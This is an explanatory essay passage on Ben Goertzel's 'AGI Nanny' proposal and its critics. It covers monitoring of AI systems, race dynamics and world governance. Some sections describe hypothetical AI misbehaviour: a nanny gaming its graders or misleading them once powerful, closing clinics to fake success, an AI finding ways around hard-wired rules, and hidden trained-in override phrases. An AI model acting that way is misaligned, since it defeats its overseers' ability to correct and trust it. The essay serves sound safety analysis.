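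The same comments call for AI to detect criminals on hidden networks and for a central world authority, perhaps the United Nations, to deal with existential risks. These additions would bring back much of what the nanny was supposed to do, but under human control.

Another reader calculated that human brains and machines would join the network with equal processing power. A billion brains, each performing 10¹⁶ operations a second, would together perform 10²⁵, and the reader expected a billion mobile devices to match that by the late 2020s. But if the machines' total then doubled every two years while the human total stayed the same, people would supply only about 3 per cent of the network's processing power ten years later.

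Another proposal combined the global brain with abundance and total transparency. The commenter argued that people with everything they need have little reason to blow things up. Abundance might well reduce violence, but Goertzel was worried about small groups. If it satisfied all but one person in a million, about 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion would still be dissatisfied. The members of Aum Shinrikyo had not lacked money or education. The commenter suggested identifying and treating such people early, perhaps with brain scans or genetic changes from birth, which could be more intrusive than anything in Goertzel's 2011 essay.

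Transparency would at least let people watch the authorities as well as each other. Brin has long favoured this and applies a similar principle to machines. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?* recommends that many different kinds of minds compete fairly and hold each other accountable. Brin told Goertzel on Mindplex that a single dominant AI's delusions would go uncriticised. People could not keep up with advanced AIs, but other AIs could, and might expose wrongdoing in return for computing resources. AIs would register an identity, and people would refuse to do business with any that did not.

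Goertzel objected that 10,000 AIs, unlike 10,000 people, could merge into a single mind, so most of them would have to want to stay separate. He also thought that an engineered mind might avoid delusion even without rivals to criticise it. But he agreed that just after human-level AGI it would be "incredibly important" to have a variety of AGIs holding each other accountable. Neither man mentioned the nanny, but Goertzel had once wanted a single machine to take charge during this period.

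### Hughes's detectors and licences

Hughes had described a more practical way of sharing out the job in his talk at the 2007 Singularity Summit in San Francisco, four years before the nanny proposal. He disliked the idea of a machine ruler and gave the example of Colossus, the film supercomputer that takes over the world because it thinks it can run things better. Goertzel's essay reminded two IEET commenters of the same film.

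Hughes worried that dangerous machine minds might evolve on computer networks as well as come out of laboratories, and that they could do damage even if they were no smarter than cockroaches. He pointed to the Storm worm, a malicious program then spreading. When researchers tried to download it for study, the infected computers flooded them with traffic. Hughes put its size at up to two million machines, while Reason (2007), in its report on the summit, put it at more than 50 million.

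He proposed that governments and security firms build on the networks that already respond to computer viruses, and develop detectors and countermeasures for machine minds with a will of their own. Anyone who wanted to use an AI as dangerous as a car would need a licence, and only accountable democratic governments would control AIs as dangerous as bombs. As a precedent, he cited the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, under which 40 countries restricted trade in certain software and supercomputers. He also wanted people to enhance their own intelligence to compete with machines.

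This plan keeps some of the checks that the nanny lacks. Voters could replace the officials in charge, and a mistake by one agency would not necessarily affect the whole world. Machine minds that accepted the obligations of a democracy could own property and vote, so they would have less reason to resist it.

But Hughes saw that the detectors might need powerful AI, and he compared the problem to a soldier trying to control an elephant on a battlefield. A weak detector could miss an advanced machine, and a strong one might be dangerous. Using several would help if they worked in different ways. Three independent detectors that each missed 10 per cent of threats would all miss only one threat in a thousand, but detectors running the same software might all miss the same ones.

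The plan also depends on having time to respond. Hughes had heard singularity enthusiasts predict that an AI could improve itself to godhood in seconds, and he granted that, if they were right, people would have to discuss how to prevent it. A detector that recognised such an AI only once it was running would be too late, and a licensing office would know only about the builders who applied. Goertzel's nanny would be more likely to find the project beforehand, because it would monitor everyone.

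## Whether a nanny is easier to build than a Friendly AI

Goertzel's plan works only if people can build a nanny well before they can build a Friendly AI. His fourth premise is that a nanny is a "significantly less difficult technological problem" than an AI that would very probably launch a good singularity. He called this commonsensical. Most of the AI risk writers who replied to him thought a nanny would be about as hard to build as a Friendly AI, and one thought it would be harder.

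### Why Goertzel thought it would be easier

Goertzel distinguished between people who thought a slightly superhuman AGI would be too hard to build and those who thought it would be too hard to turn one into a nanny, which he called "nannifying" it. Building a Friendly AI also requires building an AGI, so the comparison depends mainly on how hard nannifying is.

Goertzel found it "wholly implausible" that a self-improving AI that stayed friendly would be easier to build than a nanny, as someone had suggested to him. A Friendly AI would have to keep its goals while repeatedly rewriting itself, which he thought raised hard problems that might not be fully solvable. Even if these were solved, engineers would face difficulties that nobody could yet foresee. He also thought people could never be sure what a creation massively more intelligent than themselves would do. A nanny would hardly modify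 itself, so he considered it "merely" a very difficult and very large engineering project.

If each major rewrite could damage an AI's goals, the risk grows with the number of rewrites. Suppose the chance of damage is one in 1,000 each time. The AI would have a 99 per cent chance of still having its original goals after ten rewrites, but only a 37 per cent chance after 1,000.

Goertzel also argued from the internal design of AGIs. In his own OpenCog, and in two other designs that draw on cognitive science, MicroPsi and LIDA, the designers state the system's goals explicitly, so nannifying such a system would largely mean writing the nanny's goals into it. He conceded that an AGI copied closely from the human brain might be harder to nannify, because its designers might not understand well how it represented the world.

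### The AGI-09 survey

Goertzel cited a survey as evidence that AGI itself was feasible. He had helped run it at AGI-09, a research conference in Washington in March 2009. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes the 21 participants. Eleven were academics, six of them PhD students. The others included researchers at companies and independent organisations, an administrator at a non-profit and a software patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

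The survey asked when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to seem human, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing humans. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by a group that studies AI forecasts, gives the median estimates for passing the Turing test as a 10 per cent chance by 2020, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Participants disagreed about the order of the milestones, but none expected superhuman AI to come first.

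These answers support Goertzel's statement that many specialists expected human-level AI within decades. But AI Impacts warns that people who attend an AGI conference are probably more optimistic than other experts. Pollsters at a 2006 conference asked academics, most of whom did not work on AGI, when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of those who answered, 41 per cent said it would take more than 50 years and another 41 per cent said never.

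Much larger surveys later gave dates closer to those of AGI-09. In a 2023 survey listed by AI Impacts, with 1,714 respondents, the median date for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI was 2047. The AGI-09 group was small and self-selected, but its optimism about timing has held up fairly well. Chatbots are now so fluent that 2040 looks late for passing the Turing test.

The survey gives less support to Goertzel's claim that people could build a nanny in a couple of decades if they tried hard enough, for which he cited the Manhattan Project as a precedent. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that the experts doubted that massive funding would help much, especially if it went to only a few approaches. The questionnaire asked them to imagine $100 billion a year for AGI research, though a typo made it $1 billion in some copies. Either way, their predictions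 moved by only a few years. Some thought that so much money would slow progress by turning researchers into fundraisers and administrators. Goertzel may still have been right that a large effort would help, since companies that spent enormous sums on computing power later made many of the biggest advances.

None of the published results concerns nannifying. The closest question was how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if an open-source project, the US military or a private company built the first AGI to pass the Turing test. The answers varied widely, and four of the 21 experts put the chance above 60 per cent whoever built it. So even this optimistic group had no consensus that a human-level AGI would be easy to direct.

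### An extra wish

When Althaus linked to Goertzel's essay, he asked whether people at the Singularity Institute thought that anyone who could build a nanny could probably build a Friendly AI too. Vladimir Nesov replied that a nanny seemed "even harder". He wrote that the usual arguments about the difficulty of Friendly AI applied to a nanny about as strongly, and that its builders were also asking for a specific wish.

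Nesov did not elaborate, but Yudkowsky's plan suggests what he may have meant. A Friendly AI that worked out people's deeper wishes could decide whether humanity needed a guardian, how strict it should be and when it should leave. The builders of a nanny would have to answer these questions in advance and make the machine keep to their answers.

"Complexity of value" is the idea that people care about so many different things that no short description captures them. MinibearRex argued that anyone able to program goals into an AI smarter than humans must already have solved the problem this poses, and could therefore state all of human morality explicitly. MinibearRex thought building the AI with anything less would be "insanely dangerous".

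Suppose a guardian's only goal is to stop people from building superintelligence. It could bomb every chip factory or lock up every programmer. If its designers forbade both, it might cut off the electricity instead. They could forbid that too, but they would have to keep adding prohibitions until the list covered much of what people value. Another commenter, nazgulnarsil, called such lists of conditions an obvious way to fail.

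Goertzel could reply that a guardian needs to know less about human values than an AI that will shape the whole future. This is an advantage, but it would be much greater if the machine did nothing except guard. Goertzel also wanted his nanny to end disease and scarcity, which would involve it in decisions about nearly every part of life.

Goertzel also wanted the nanny to have enormous power. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the complexity of human values suggests it could be very hard to create AGIs that would not do immense damage if they had enough power. On this view, an AI can be dangerous without being vastly intelligent. In his reply to Althaus, jimrandomh called the nanny the best of Goertzel's proposals that he knew of, but thought that building an AI with limited intelligence and full control of the world would involve most of the difficulties of building a Friendly AI.

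Sotala and Yampolskiy did not include the nanny among the proposals they considered most promising. For the long term, they favoured AIs that learn human values and AIs with human-like minds. Both are meant to give a machine values without anyone having to list them.

### "FAI-complete"

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director of the Singularity Institute, and his colleague Anna Salamon gave the objection a name in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They would welcome the extra time a nanny could provide, but suspected that building one was "FAI-complete", or nearly so, meaning that its builders would have to solve all or almost all the problems of Friendly AI. The term is modelled on ones in computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

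One of the problems they had in mind was keeping an AI's goals stable while it radically modified itself. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel complained that the paper dismissed his idea too quickly and gave no reasons. He thought people could probably build a nanny significantly more intelligent than humans without designing it for radical self-modification. Muehlhauser agreed that the idea deserved several papers of its own, but he expected advanced AIs to want to improve themselves, as people do, because it would help them achieve their goals.

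If Goertzel is right that the nanny would stay roughly as it was built, its builders could skip the large problem of showing that its goals would survive a long series of rewrites, each by a more intelligent version than the last. The nanny's behavior would also be easier to predict, though still not easy.

The other problems would remain. Somebody would have to state the right goals and make sure the machine pursued them. The goals would have to keep their meaning for two centuries in a changing world, which is difficult even for an AI that never edits itself, as jimrandomh pointed out. People would also need some way to correct mistakes, and this might be even harder with a nanny. A Friendly AI could use its growing intelligence to work out what its makers had meant, while a nanny could learn new facts but would have to interpret its instructions with much the same ability it had at launch.

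So "FAI-complete" is too strong if the nanny really does stay as it is, but "nearly so" could still be right, depending on how hard the skipped problem is compared with the rest. Suppose researchers have a 0.3 probability of specifying good goals in time for either machine. A Friendly AI must also keep those goals as it rewrites itself, and a nanny must also be able to police the world, which we can suppose has a probability of 0.8. If the probability of keeping the goals is 0.1, the Friendly AI project succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and the nanny project with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which makes the nanny eight times as likely to succeed, as Goertzel would expect. But if the probability of keeping the goals is 0.9, the Friendly AI project succeeds with probability 0.27 and is slightly more likely to succeed than the nanny, as Nesov would expect.

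The disagreement therefore goes back to whether the main difficulty is choosing an AI's goals, as Yudkowsky thought, or making sure the AI keeps them, as Goertzel thought.

### Whether Omohundro's drives need competitors

Muehlhauser's reply relied on an argument by Stephen Omohundro, the AI researcher who had discussed the "AGI Nanny" with Goertzel in 2011. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) summarise his list of "basic AI drives" in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. Omohundro argued that any advanced AI would very likely want to be rational, protect itself, acquire resources, preserve its goals and avoid counterfeit satisfaction. An AI that wanted to cure patients, for example, would get only counterfeit satisfaction from changing their records to say they were well.

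In the 2011 essay, Goertzel called Omohundro's paper an instant classic but described its arguments as mainly evolutionary. He thought they applied to an AI that had to compete for survival with others about as intelligent and powerful as itself. The nanny would have no such competitors unless somebody secretly built one or aliens arrived. One of its goals would be to prevent people from catching up with it.

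But Omohundro's argument comes from standard microeconomic theory, as Sotala and Yampolskiy explain it, and does not depend on evolution in this way. The first part is that certain things, such as extra resources and continued existence, are useful for almost any goal. The second is that others could exploit an agent whose preferences break certain rules of rationality. For example, if an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader could keep charging it a small fee to swap one for another until it ran out of money.

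Only the argument about exploitation involves anyone besides the agent, and the trader who exploits it need not be its equal. A nanny with no rivals whose goal was to abolish disease would still have a reason to acquire more laboratories, because they would help it do so, and to protect its computers, because it could not cure anyone if they burned down. Competition would give it more reasons to do both, and in a population of AIs, competition would favour those that seized the most.

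In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Muehlhauser agreed that a population of distinct, competing AGIs was unlikely, but said he had never thought the argument required one. He preferred Nick Bostrom's more recent version, in which some intermediate aims would help an AI achieve a wide range of final goals, and many intelligent agents would therefore probably pursue them.

Goertzel accepted that these aims would be useful, but not that many AIs would therefore pursue them. He thought this assumed that something like natural selection, rather than careful engineering, had produced the AIs. He also complained that a claim about "a wide range" of goals was much weaker than a claim about nearly all of them. Muehlhauser answered that intelligent systems make plans and don't just carry out fixed rules. He argued that if designers hard-wired a rule against one of these aims, a superhuman AI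 would see that it could achieve more by finding a way around the rule.

Later writers mostly agreed with Muehlhauser about self-improvement. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists it as an instrumental goal of almost any AGI, one the AGI would pursue because it helps with other goals.

Extra resources would clearly help the nanny with the goals Goertzel gave it, so it matters little how many other goals they would help with. Goertzel also wanted the nanny to stay more powerful than everyone else, so we can predict that it would seek power without Omohundro's argument. It is still uncertain whether the nanny would respect its limits.

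Goertzel had a better answer than the one he gave. Muehlhauser's point applies best to a rule imposed from outside, such as a separate program that shuts an AI down whenever it edits its own code, because the AI might want to get rid of that program. But the nanny's inhibition against rapidly becoming more intelligent would be one of its own goals, so it would have no reason to look for ways around it. The argument that Goertzel dismissed even partly supports him, because Omohundro's list includes a drive to preserve existing goals, and a nanny with that drive would try to protect its inhibition.

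This defence works only if the inhibition covers everything its designers had in mind. A nanny might not count moving its existing program to much faster computers as modifying its intelligence. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* reports Bostrom's estimate that an AGI might think up to a million times faster than a human and do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day.

In their 2012 paper, Goertzel and Pitt describe a nanny that is not inclined toward radical self-modification "or reproduction", which would address MinibearRex's worry that it might build a smarter machine. But someone would have to define reproduction precisely enough to tell a new AI from ordinary software. Limiting the nanny's growth therefore helps keep its goals stable but makes them harder to specify.

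### How far explicit goals would control a nanny

Goertzel and Pitt were also more cautious about explicit goals than the 2011 essay was. They admitted that writing goals into a system gives "no guarantee" that it will pursue them, because the system's other processes might interfere. They still thought a system with explicit goals would be safer than a copy of the human brain, partly because people often abuse great power when no one oversees them.

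They wanted a significant share of an AGI's activity, but not all of it, to serve its explicit goals. OpenCog would also act spontaneously, which they thought useful when the system could not find a way to reach a goal. To keep this safe, the system could try to predict whether a spontaneous action would harm its goals, but this check would miss any harm the system failed to predict.

They also suggested storing each important goal within a network of related ideas. If someone deleted the goal, the surrounding ideas might still steer the system in much the same direction. But the network would also shape what the goal meant, so that meaning could drift as the related ideas changed. A nanny's idea of "disease", for instance, would depend on its ideas of health, ageing and normal behaviour.

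OpenCog offered little evidence either way. Its test agents lived in a virtual world and had simple needs, such as energy, certainty and company. The researchers had not chosen these needs in order to make the agents friendly. In January 2012, Goertzel told Muehlhauser that his team had implemented perhaps half of the design. He expected the finished system to begin as a childlike mind that people would have to educate. So when he judged that such systems would be fairly easy to nannify, nobody had yet seen one pursue a goal as complicated as any of the nanny's.

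Another difficulty came up in Goertzel's conversation with Muehlhauser. Goertzel doubted that a superintelligence could have the sole goal of rearranging every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a great deal of computing, so any highly intelligent system in the real world might also rely on something like unconscious processes. These might make it drift away from some goals, especially stupid ones. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this.

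Goertzel also thought Bostrom's example of a machine that cares only about calculating the digits of pi was implausible. A commenter on the dialogue disagreed, pointing out that some people happily spend their lives on pi, inventing new methods and building special computers to calculate it.

If Goertzel was right about goal drift, his argument would also apply to the nanny, whose value depends on keeping its explicit goals for 200 years. As a first attempt, he defined a stupid goal as one that an intelligent system would be unlikely to end up with if it could revise its goals through experience. He might say that protecting people is a sensible goal and would last, but an inhibition against becoming more intelligent might well be stupid by this definition. The nanny could not deliberately revise its goals, but the unconscious processes he described might still change them.

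### Different standards of safety

At the end of the dialogue, Goertzel said he had a strong intuition that people could develop OpenCog into a human-level AGI, and that if they raised it properly it would be benevolent and help launch a good singularity. This seems to conflict with his fourth premise. If a well-raised AGI would probably help launch a good singularity, achieving one would not be so much harder than building a nanny.

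The conflict disappears if one takes the word "predictably" in the premise seriously. Goertzel admitted that he could make a rational case only that OpenCog *might* turn out benevolent. The Friendly AI in his 2011 essay would be "guaranteed (or near-guaranteed)" to stay friendly. He and Pitt later wrote that they did not think a guarantee was achievable, and they aimed instead for AGIs significantly more likely than not to be friendly.

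Goertzel held the nanny to a lower standard than a Friendly AI. He accepted that it would be risky and asked only whether it was better than the alternatives. A machine that will probably work is nearly always easier to build than one that almost certainly will, so some of the difference in difficulty he saw came from asking more of a Friendly AI. A nanny that was almost certain to behave would need much of the theory he considered out of reach. If a machine only has to be likely to work, an AGI with good values and no limit on its growth might not be much harder to build than a nanny, although people would have no second chance if it turned out badly.

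Goertzel and Pitt also wrote that it was "unclear" whether a nanny would be easier to create than an unpredictable AGI that dramatically improved itself. The 2011 premise instead compared the nanny with a Friendly AI, which has to keep good goals as it improves itself. An unpredictable AGI only has to improve itself, so Goertzel could consistently believe that it was about as hard to build as the nanny and that a Friendly AI was much harder than either. He and Pitt thought that people might be able to build the nanny and the unpredictable AGI with similar technology, perhaps starting from the same OpenCog code.

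### What today's models suggest

Goertzel expected designers to write down an AGI's goals. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that acquire their behaviour through training, and they contain no list of goals that a programmer could replace with the nanny's. Developers can give a model written instructions, but how faithfully it follows them depends on its training.

Language models have learned a great deal from people's writing about what they value, so they can work out that an instruction to prevent an epidemic doesn't mean killing the patients. This makes both a nanny and a Friendly AI easier to instruct than Goertzel's critics expected. MinibearRex, for example, assumed that the builders would have to state human morality explicitly. The builders would still have to make the model act on what it understands, because, as Sotala and Yampolskiy observe about people,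 someone can understand another person's values and still disagree with them.

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sometimes gives high scores to work that only looks good, the model may learn to aim for high scores instead of what its developers want.

A nanny with this tendency might do excellent work as long as its graders could see the results, then mislead them once it had the power to do so. A commenter on the second part of the dialogue had described a similar problem in 2012. An AI can learn about the world only through its sensors, the commenter wrote, so a machine whose goal was to have as many paperclips as possible might put one in a box of mirrors. A nanny could likewise appear to abolish disease by closing the clinics that report it. The commenter thought people could avoid this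 problem by using AI for well-defined tasks inside a simulation, such as designing microchips, but a nanny would have to work in the real world.

Today's models also show that it is easy to stop an AI from rewriting itself. An ordinary model's internal settings stay fixed until somebody trains it again. But a fixed model can still become more capable if people give it better tools, more time on each problem or more copies to work with. It would also become out of date over 200 years, and people would presumably want to retrain it. Each round of training could change its goals, much as rewriting itself could change a self-improving AI's goals.

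This gives Goertzel's premise some support, because a machine that rarely changed would have fewer chances to lose good goals. But it would need good goals in the first place, and staying the same would not make a nanny safer if it had never learned to respect its limits.

Tests could catch some faults of that kind if the builders ran them before giving the machine control of the world. But a test shows only what a machine does, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. A machine whose goal was to protect people might give the same answers as one whose goal was to get high scores from its graders.

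The builders could tell these two models apart more easily if they could read a model's goals directly. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside neural networks, but nobody can yet reliably read a large model's goals from its parameters.

Goertzel said that nannifying an AGI might be a serious problem if its designers poorly understood how it represented the world. He was thinking of machines that imitated the brain, but the same is true of the trained networks developers build now. Before giving such a network control of the world, its builders would have to judge its goals mainly by how it behaved in tests.

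## Getting it built first and accepted worldwide

Even a nanny that passed every test would protect nobody until it had power over every country. Critics told Goertzel that this would require a world government, and in the 2011 essay he more or less agreed. He thought a nanny could conceivably be installed in two ways. One party could build it and put it in charge without permission, or the most powerful governments could cooperate more closely than they did at the time.

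The nanny's builders would also have to finish before anyone else built a more intelligent machine. Chalmers argued in 2012 that they would probably finish too late.

### Taking control without permission

Anyone who installed a nanny by force would have to overcome states with nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) explain how advanced AI might make this possible. A state that had advanced AI to itself for a few months could use it to speed up the rest of its research. The state might then be many generations of technology ahead of its rivals and able to disarm them safely. Shulman and Armstrong did not expect military robots to be enough, because a country with slightly older weapons can still deter an attack.

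Countries have held long technological leads before. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so the United States had a monopoly for four years, even though Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. The United States did not use those years to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Shulman and Armstrong thought that an intelligence explosion could make it possible to keep a monopoly with much less spending and far fewer deaths.

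A project that built the first AGI might also end up governing the world without planning to, according to Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026). The project's board would probably have the final say over what the AGI did. If the AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board could use it to build an army, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from developing a rival. The note treats a private company as the least likely to reach this position, because its government would start out much stronger and could take it over. Other countries might hold back a leading state by threatening war or cutting off chipmaking components until it shared its model. The LessWrong post *Narrow AI Nanny* proposes gaining the necessary advantage with narrow AI instead.

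An attempt to install a nanny could start a war. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the economist James Miller's warning that a country losing the race to AGI might launch a nuclear first strike, even if it expected retaliation to kill most of its own population. Miller thought the mere possibility that a rival was close to AGI might be enough to provoke a strike. A plan to impose a nanny would give other countries an especially good reason to attack, because they would lose control of their own affairs for up to 200 years. The builders would therefore want to work in secret, which would prevent outsiders from checking what they were building.

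Imposing the nanny by force is also hard to reconcile with its majority clause. If one country tried to impose it and most people were opposed, a nanny that worked as designed might refuse to take control. Its builders would have to weaken the clause or persuade people first. Goertzel and Pitt listed the question of how a nanny could come to power ethically among the practical obstacles but did not answer it.

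### Agreement among the great powers

Goertzel gave two reasons to think governments might cooperate. He believed that the world was "clearly moving in the direction of greater international unity", though not steadily. He also expected leaders to find cooperation much easier once they saw how dangerous the new technologies were.

Events since 2011 count against the first belief. Britain left the European Union, the United States and Russia abandoned their treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and Russia invaded Ukraine. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) describes AI as rising during a transition to an "increasingly disordered world". But states can cooperate without being friendly. The same essay lists arrangements that governments made to manage nuclear weapons, mostly during the Cold War, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and several arms-control treaties between the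 United States and the Soviet Union.

The Cold War also gives Goertzel's second belief some support. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Within a year they had set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

However, neither agreement gave anyone authority over the two governments. The nearest precedent for such authority is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed an international body to own or control dangerous atomic work everywhere. The Americans would give up their bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first, and the plan failed. A nanny would raise the same dispute, because each government would want the others to hand over their weapons and data centres before it did.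 It would also require a greater sacrifice than the missile treaty, because no country could withdraw from the nanny's control. The United States left the treaty in 2019 by giving six months' notice.

### Who would control the builders

Even governments that wanted a nanny would worry about the people who built it. Goertzel thought hiding an override in it would endanger its builders, because anyone who suspected an override might capture and torture them for the password.

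This is a weak deterrent. The builders would face the same danger if people wrongly suspected them of having an override password, since they could not easily prove that none existed. And if they did have one and launched the nanny successfully, it could protect them from kidnappers.

Goertzel's other answer was an open, international and democratic project. He and Pitt distrusted any elite group that claimed to know what was best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They pointed out that somebody could attack a secret project or subvert its leaders, and that a member could defect to a rival. They also argued that outsiders would find mistakes in published software that a closed team would miss.

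Openness would not reveal every override in a modern AI system. If the builders trained a neural network to obey anyone who used a certain phrase, that behaviour would be spread across its parameters instead of appearing as a readable line of code. Inspectors would need to watch the training as well as examine the finished model.

An open project, Goertzel's remedy for overrides, would also make it harder for the nanny to be built first, because competitors could copy the code and leave out the restrictions. Goertzel and Pitt imagined a team with its own version of the nanny's code hurrying to start the singularity first.

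Forethought's note argues that, if the first AGI project might become a world government, a coalition of democratic countries should run it, as a compromise between a secret national project and one open to everybody. If one government in the coalition became authoritarian, the others could resist. The note cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

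The coalition would govern under a temporary agreement, as the countries behind the satellite organisation Intelsat once did, and would renegotiate it after a fixed number of years. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes. If votes depended on population, a country could seize power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Giving every country one vote would give each person in about 100 smaller countries at least 100 times as much voting power as an American.

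A coalition like this might be easier to form than a world government, but it would leave out China, which has some of the strongest AI companies. Forethought proposes offering outsiders major benefits and credible assurances that the coalition will respect their sovereignty. A nanny's builders could offer the benefits, but they couldn't credibly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, because the nanny would have to police every country.

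### Chalmers's race objection

One of the first people to comment on Goertzel's essay thought the nanny would be "too slow", because other people would be building AGIs at the same time. Several AGIs might appear together, some of them warlike, and the nanny would not necessarily be the most powerful of them.

Chalmers generalized this worry in his 2012 reply to the symposium. A nanny is an AI of a certain intelligence with added restrictions and duties, so it must be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time somebody has built a nanny at level *n*, somebody else will probably have built an ordinary AI at level *n* + 1. The nanny would then already be obsolete, because it might not be able to outwit the machines it was supposed to control.

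Suppose two equally good teams reach the same level of AI on the same day. One spends 24 months adding the nanny's safeguards, while the other keeps improving its system and gains a level every 8 months. When the first team launches its nanny, it is three levels behind the other team's system.

The gap would be larger if AI systems sped up their own development. If the rival needed 8 months for the first level and each later level took half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, it would in theory pass every level within 16 months, 8 months before the nanny was ready.

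This argument applies even if Goertzel is right that a nanny is easier to build than a Friendly AI, because the nanny's developers would also be competing with every project that takes no precautions, and one of those could finish first.

Chalmers thought a huge amount of coordination might solve the problem, perhaps through a worldwide Manhattan Project with resources "far outstripping any other project". He doubted this was feasible and thought the risks were enormous. A single breakaway project could lead to a worse outcome than if nobody had tried to build a nanny.

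He did not say why it would be worse, but there are plausible reasons. The careful laboratories would have joined the common project, so the breakaway group might have no responsible competitor close behind it. It might also take the project's research with it. If governments had already connected the surveillance systems and robots to prepare for the nanny, a rogue AI could try to take them over.

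The danger grows with the number of groups able to break away. If 10 groups each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so before the nanny was ready, the chance that at least one did would be about 10 per cent. With 100 groups, it would be 63 per cent. It would therefore be best to start while few organisations could build advanced AI, but fewer leaders would see a reason to cooperate then.

### Ways to win the race

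The nanny could overcome its handicap if its builders began far enough ahead. If *s* is the number of months that the safeguards take, *l* the builders' lead in months and *g* the time a rival needs to gain a level, the nanny starts

(*s* − *l*) / *g*

levels behind. With the earlier numbers, a lead of 16 months would leave it one level behind and a lead of 24 months would make it equal. It would need 32 months to be one level ahead. Leads of that length look unlikely today, when, by Epoch AI's estimate, even models that run on home computers are a year or less behind the best ones.

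Safeguards that took less time to build would have the same effect as a longer lead. If they took 4 months instead of 24, the nanny would be only half a level behind. This could happen if the work that made an AI obey its goals also made it more useful, because then every company would do much of that work anyway.

Governments could also enforce a worldwide halt on rival projects for the 24 months, so that the nanny's builders would not fall behind. But governments that could prevent all dangerous AI development for two years would already be doing one of the nanny's main jobs, and they might decide to keep doing it themselves. Goertzel could answer that a two-year emergency effort is easier to sustain than a 200-year one, and that a halt would become harder to enforce as computers improved.

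Shulman and Armstrong suggested another possibility. If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers might use the systems to enforce safety rules on everyone and then "go slow". They could use an ordinary AI to hold back their rivals before finishing a complete nanny, and add the safeguards afterwards. But people would be giving great power to a machine before making it safe.

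Intelligence might also matter less than Chalmers's levels suggest. A rival that was one level ahead but ran in a single data centre would depend on electricity, chips and people. If every major government supported the nanny, they could cut off the rival's power. Chalmers's objection is much stronger if a small group builds the nanny alone, or if the rival is far enough ahead to escape or to manipulate the people around it.

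### Why rivals might not slow down together

All the large governments might be safer if they built AI slowly, but each might still choose to hurry. Shulman and Armstrong describe this as a collective action problem. An accident would threaten everyone, while most of the benefit of finishing first would go to the winner.

Suppose that two countries each value winning at 100, losing at 0 and a disaster at −100. If both are careful, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, the risk of disaster is 20 per cent, and the country that rushes has a 90 per cent chance of winning if no disaster occurs. If both rush, the risk is 40 per cent and their chances of winning are equal again. The table gives the average result for country A, then for country B.

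| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50, 50 | −12, 52 |
| A rushes | 52, −12 | −10, −10 |

Whatever B does, A gets a slightly better result by rushing, and the same is true for B. So both rush, and each gets −10 instead of the 50 they could have had.

Sharing the benefits would change this. If the two countries split the 100 equally no matter who won, a country that rushed alone would get only 20, compared with 50 for being careful. A nanny that abolished scarcity everywhere would be one way to do this, so Goertzel's plan contains part of a solution. But governments would slow down only if they believed the benefits would be shared, and some may care more about power over their rivals than about food and medicine.

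In Shulman and Armstrong's own mathematical model, the risk depends on how many competitors there are, how much their development times vary by chance, how much speed they gain by accepting risk, and how strongly they prefer that the first AI be safe. They also point out that the countries with the most optimistic estimates of the danger would probably take the lead, so a race could be dangerous even if every government wanted to avoid a catastrophe.

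Sotala and Yampolskiy collect arguments on both sides about whether states would cooperate. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) compared AGI with nuclear weapons and thought AGI could be so destabilising that leaders would cooperate more than usual. He and Armstrong later argued that a country can tolerate another nuclear power because deterrence still protects it, but that deterrence would not protect it from a rival's intelligence explosion, so it would gain more from an agreement.

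By contrast, the physicist Mark Gubrud argued that automation could make countries less dependent on one another. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that even one country's refusal to cooperate might lead to catastrophe, and that limits in some countries could encourage others to work faster. Companies would lobby for rules that suited them. Researchers who saw the rules as a nuisance might follow their wording but ignore their purpose.

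Sotala and Yampolskiy still favoured regulation in general. They observed that international rules already govern many technologies and that an AGI arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes. This is a good reason to attempt an agreement, but most existing rules limit what states may do and leave them in charge.

### The "AGI Sputnik"

Goertzel expected visible danger to bring leaders together, but he and Pitt were much more pessimistic in their 2012 paper. They defined an "AGI Sputnik" as an achievement that would convince the public and policymakers that useful human-level AGI was possible in the short to medium term. They argued that governments would be unlikely to ban AGI research before or after such an achievement.

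Before such a moment, governments would see mainly the benefits. Goertzel and Pitt found it absurd to imagine the United States forcing people to give up Google and return to the 1997 AltaVista search engine on the grounds that language processing was a step towards AGI. Wall Street firms would not give up AI trading systems while foreign competitors kept theirs. If the government limited the intelligence of characters in video games, hackers would release smarter ones.

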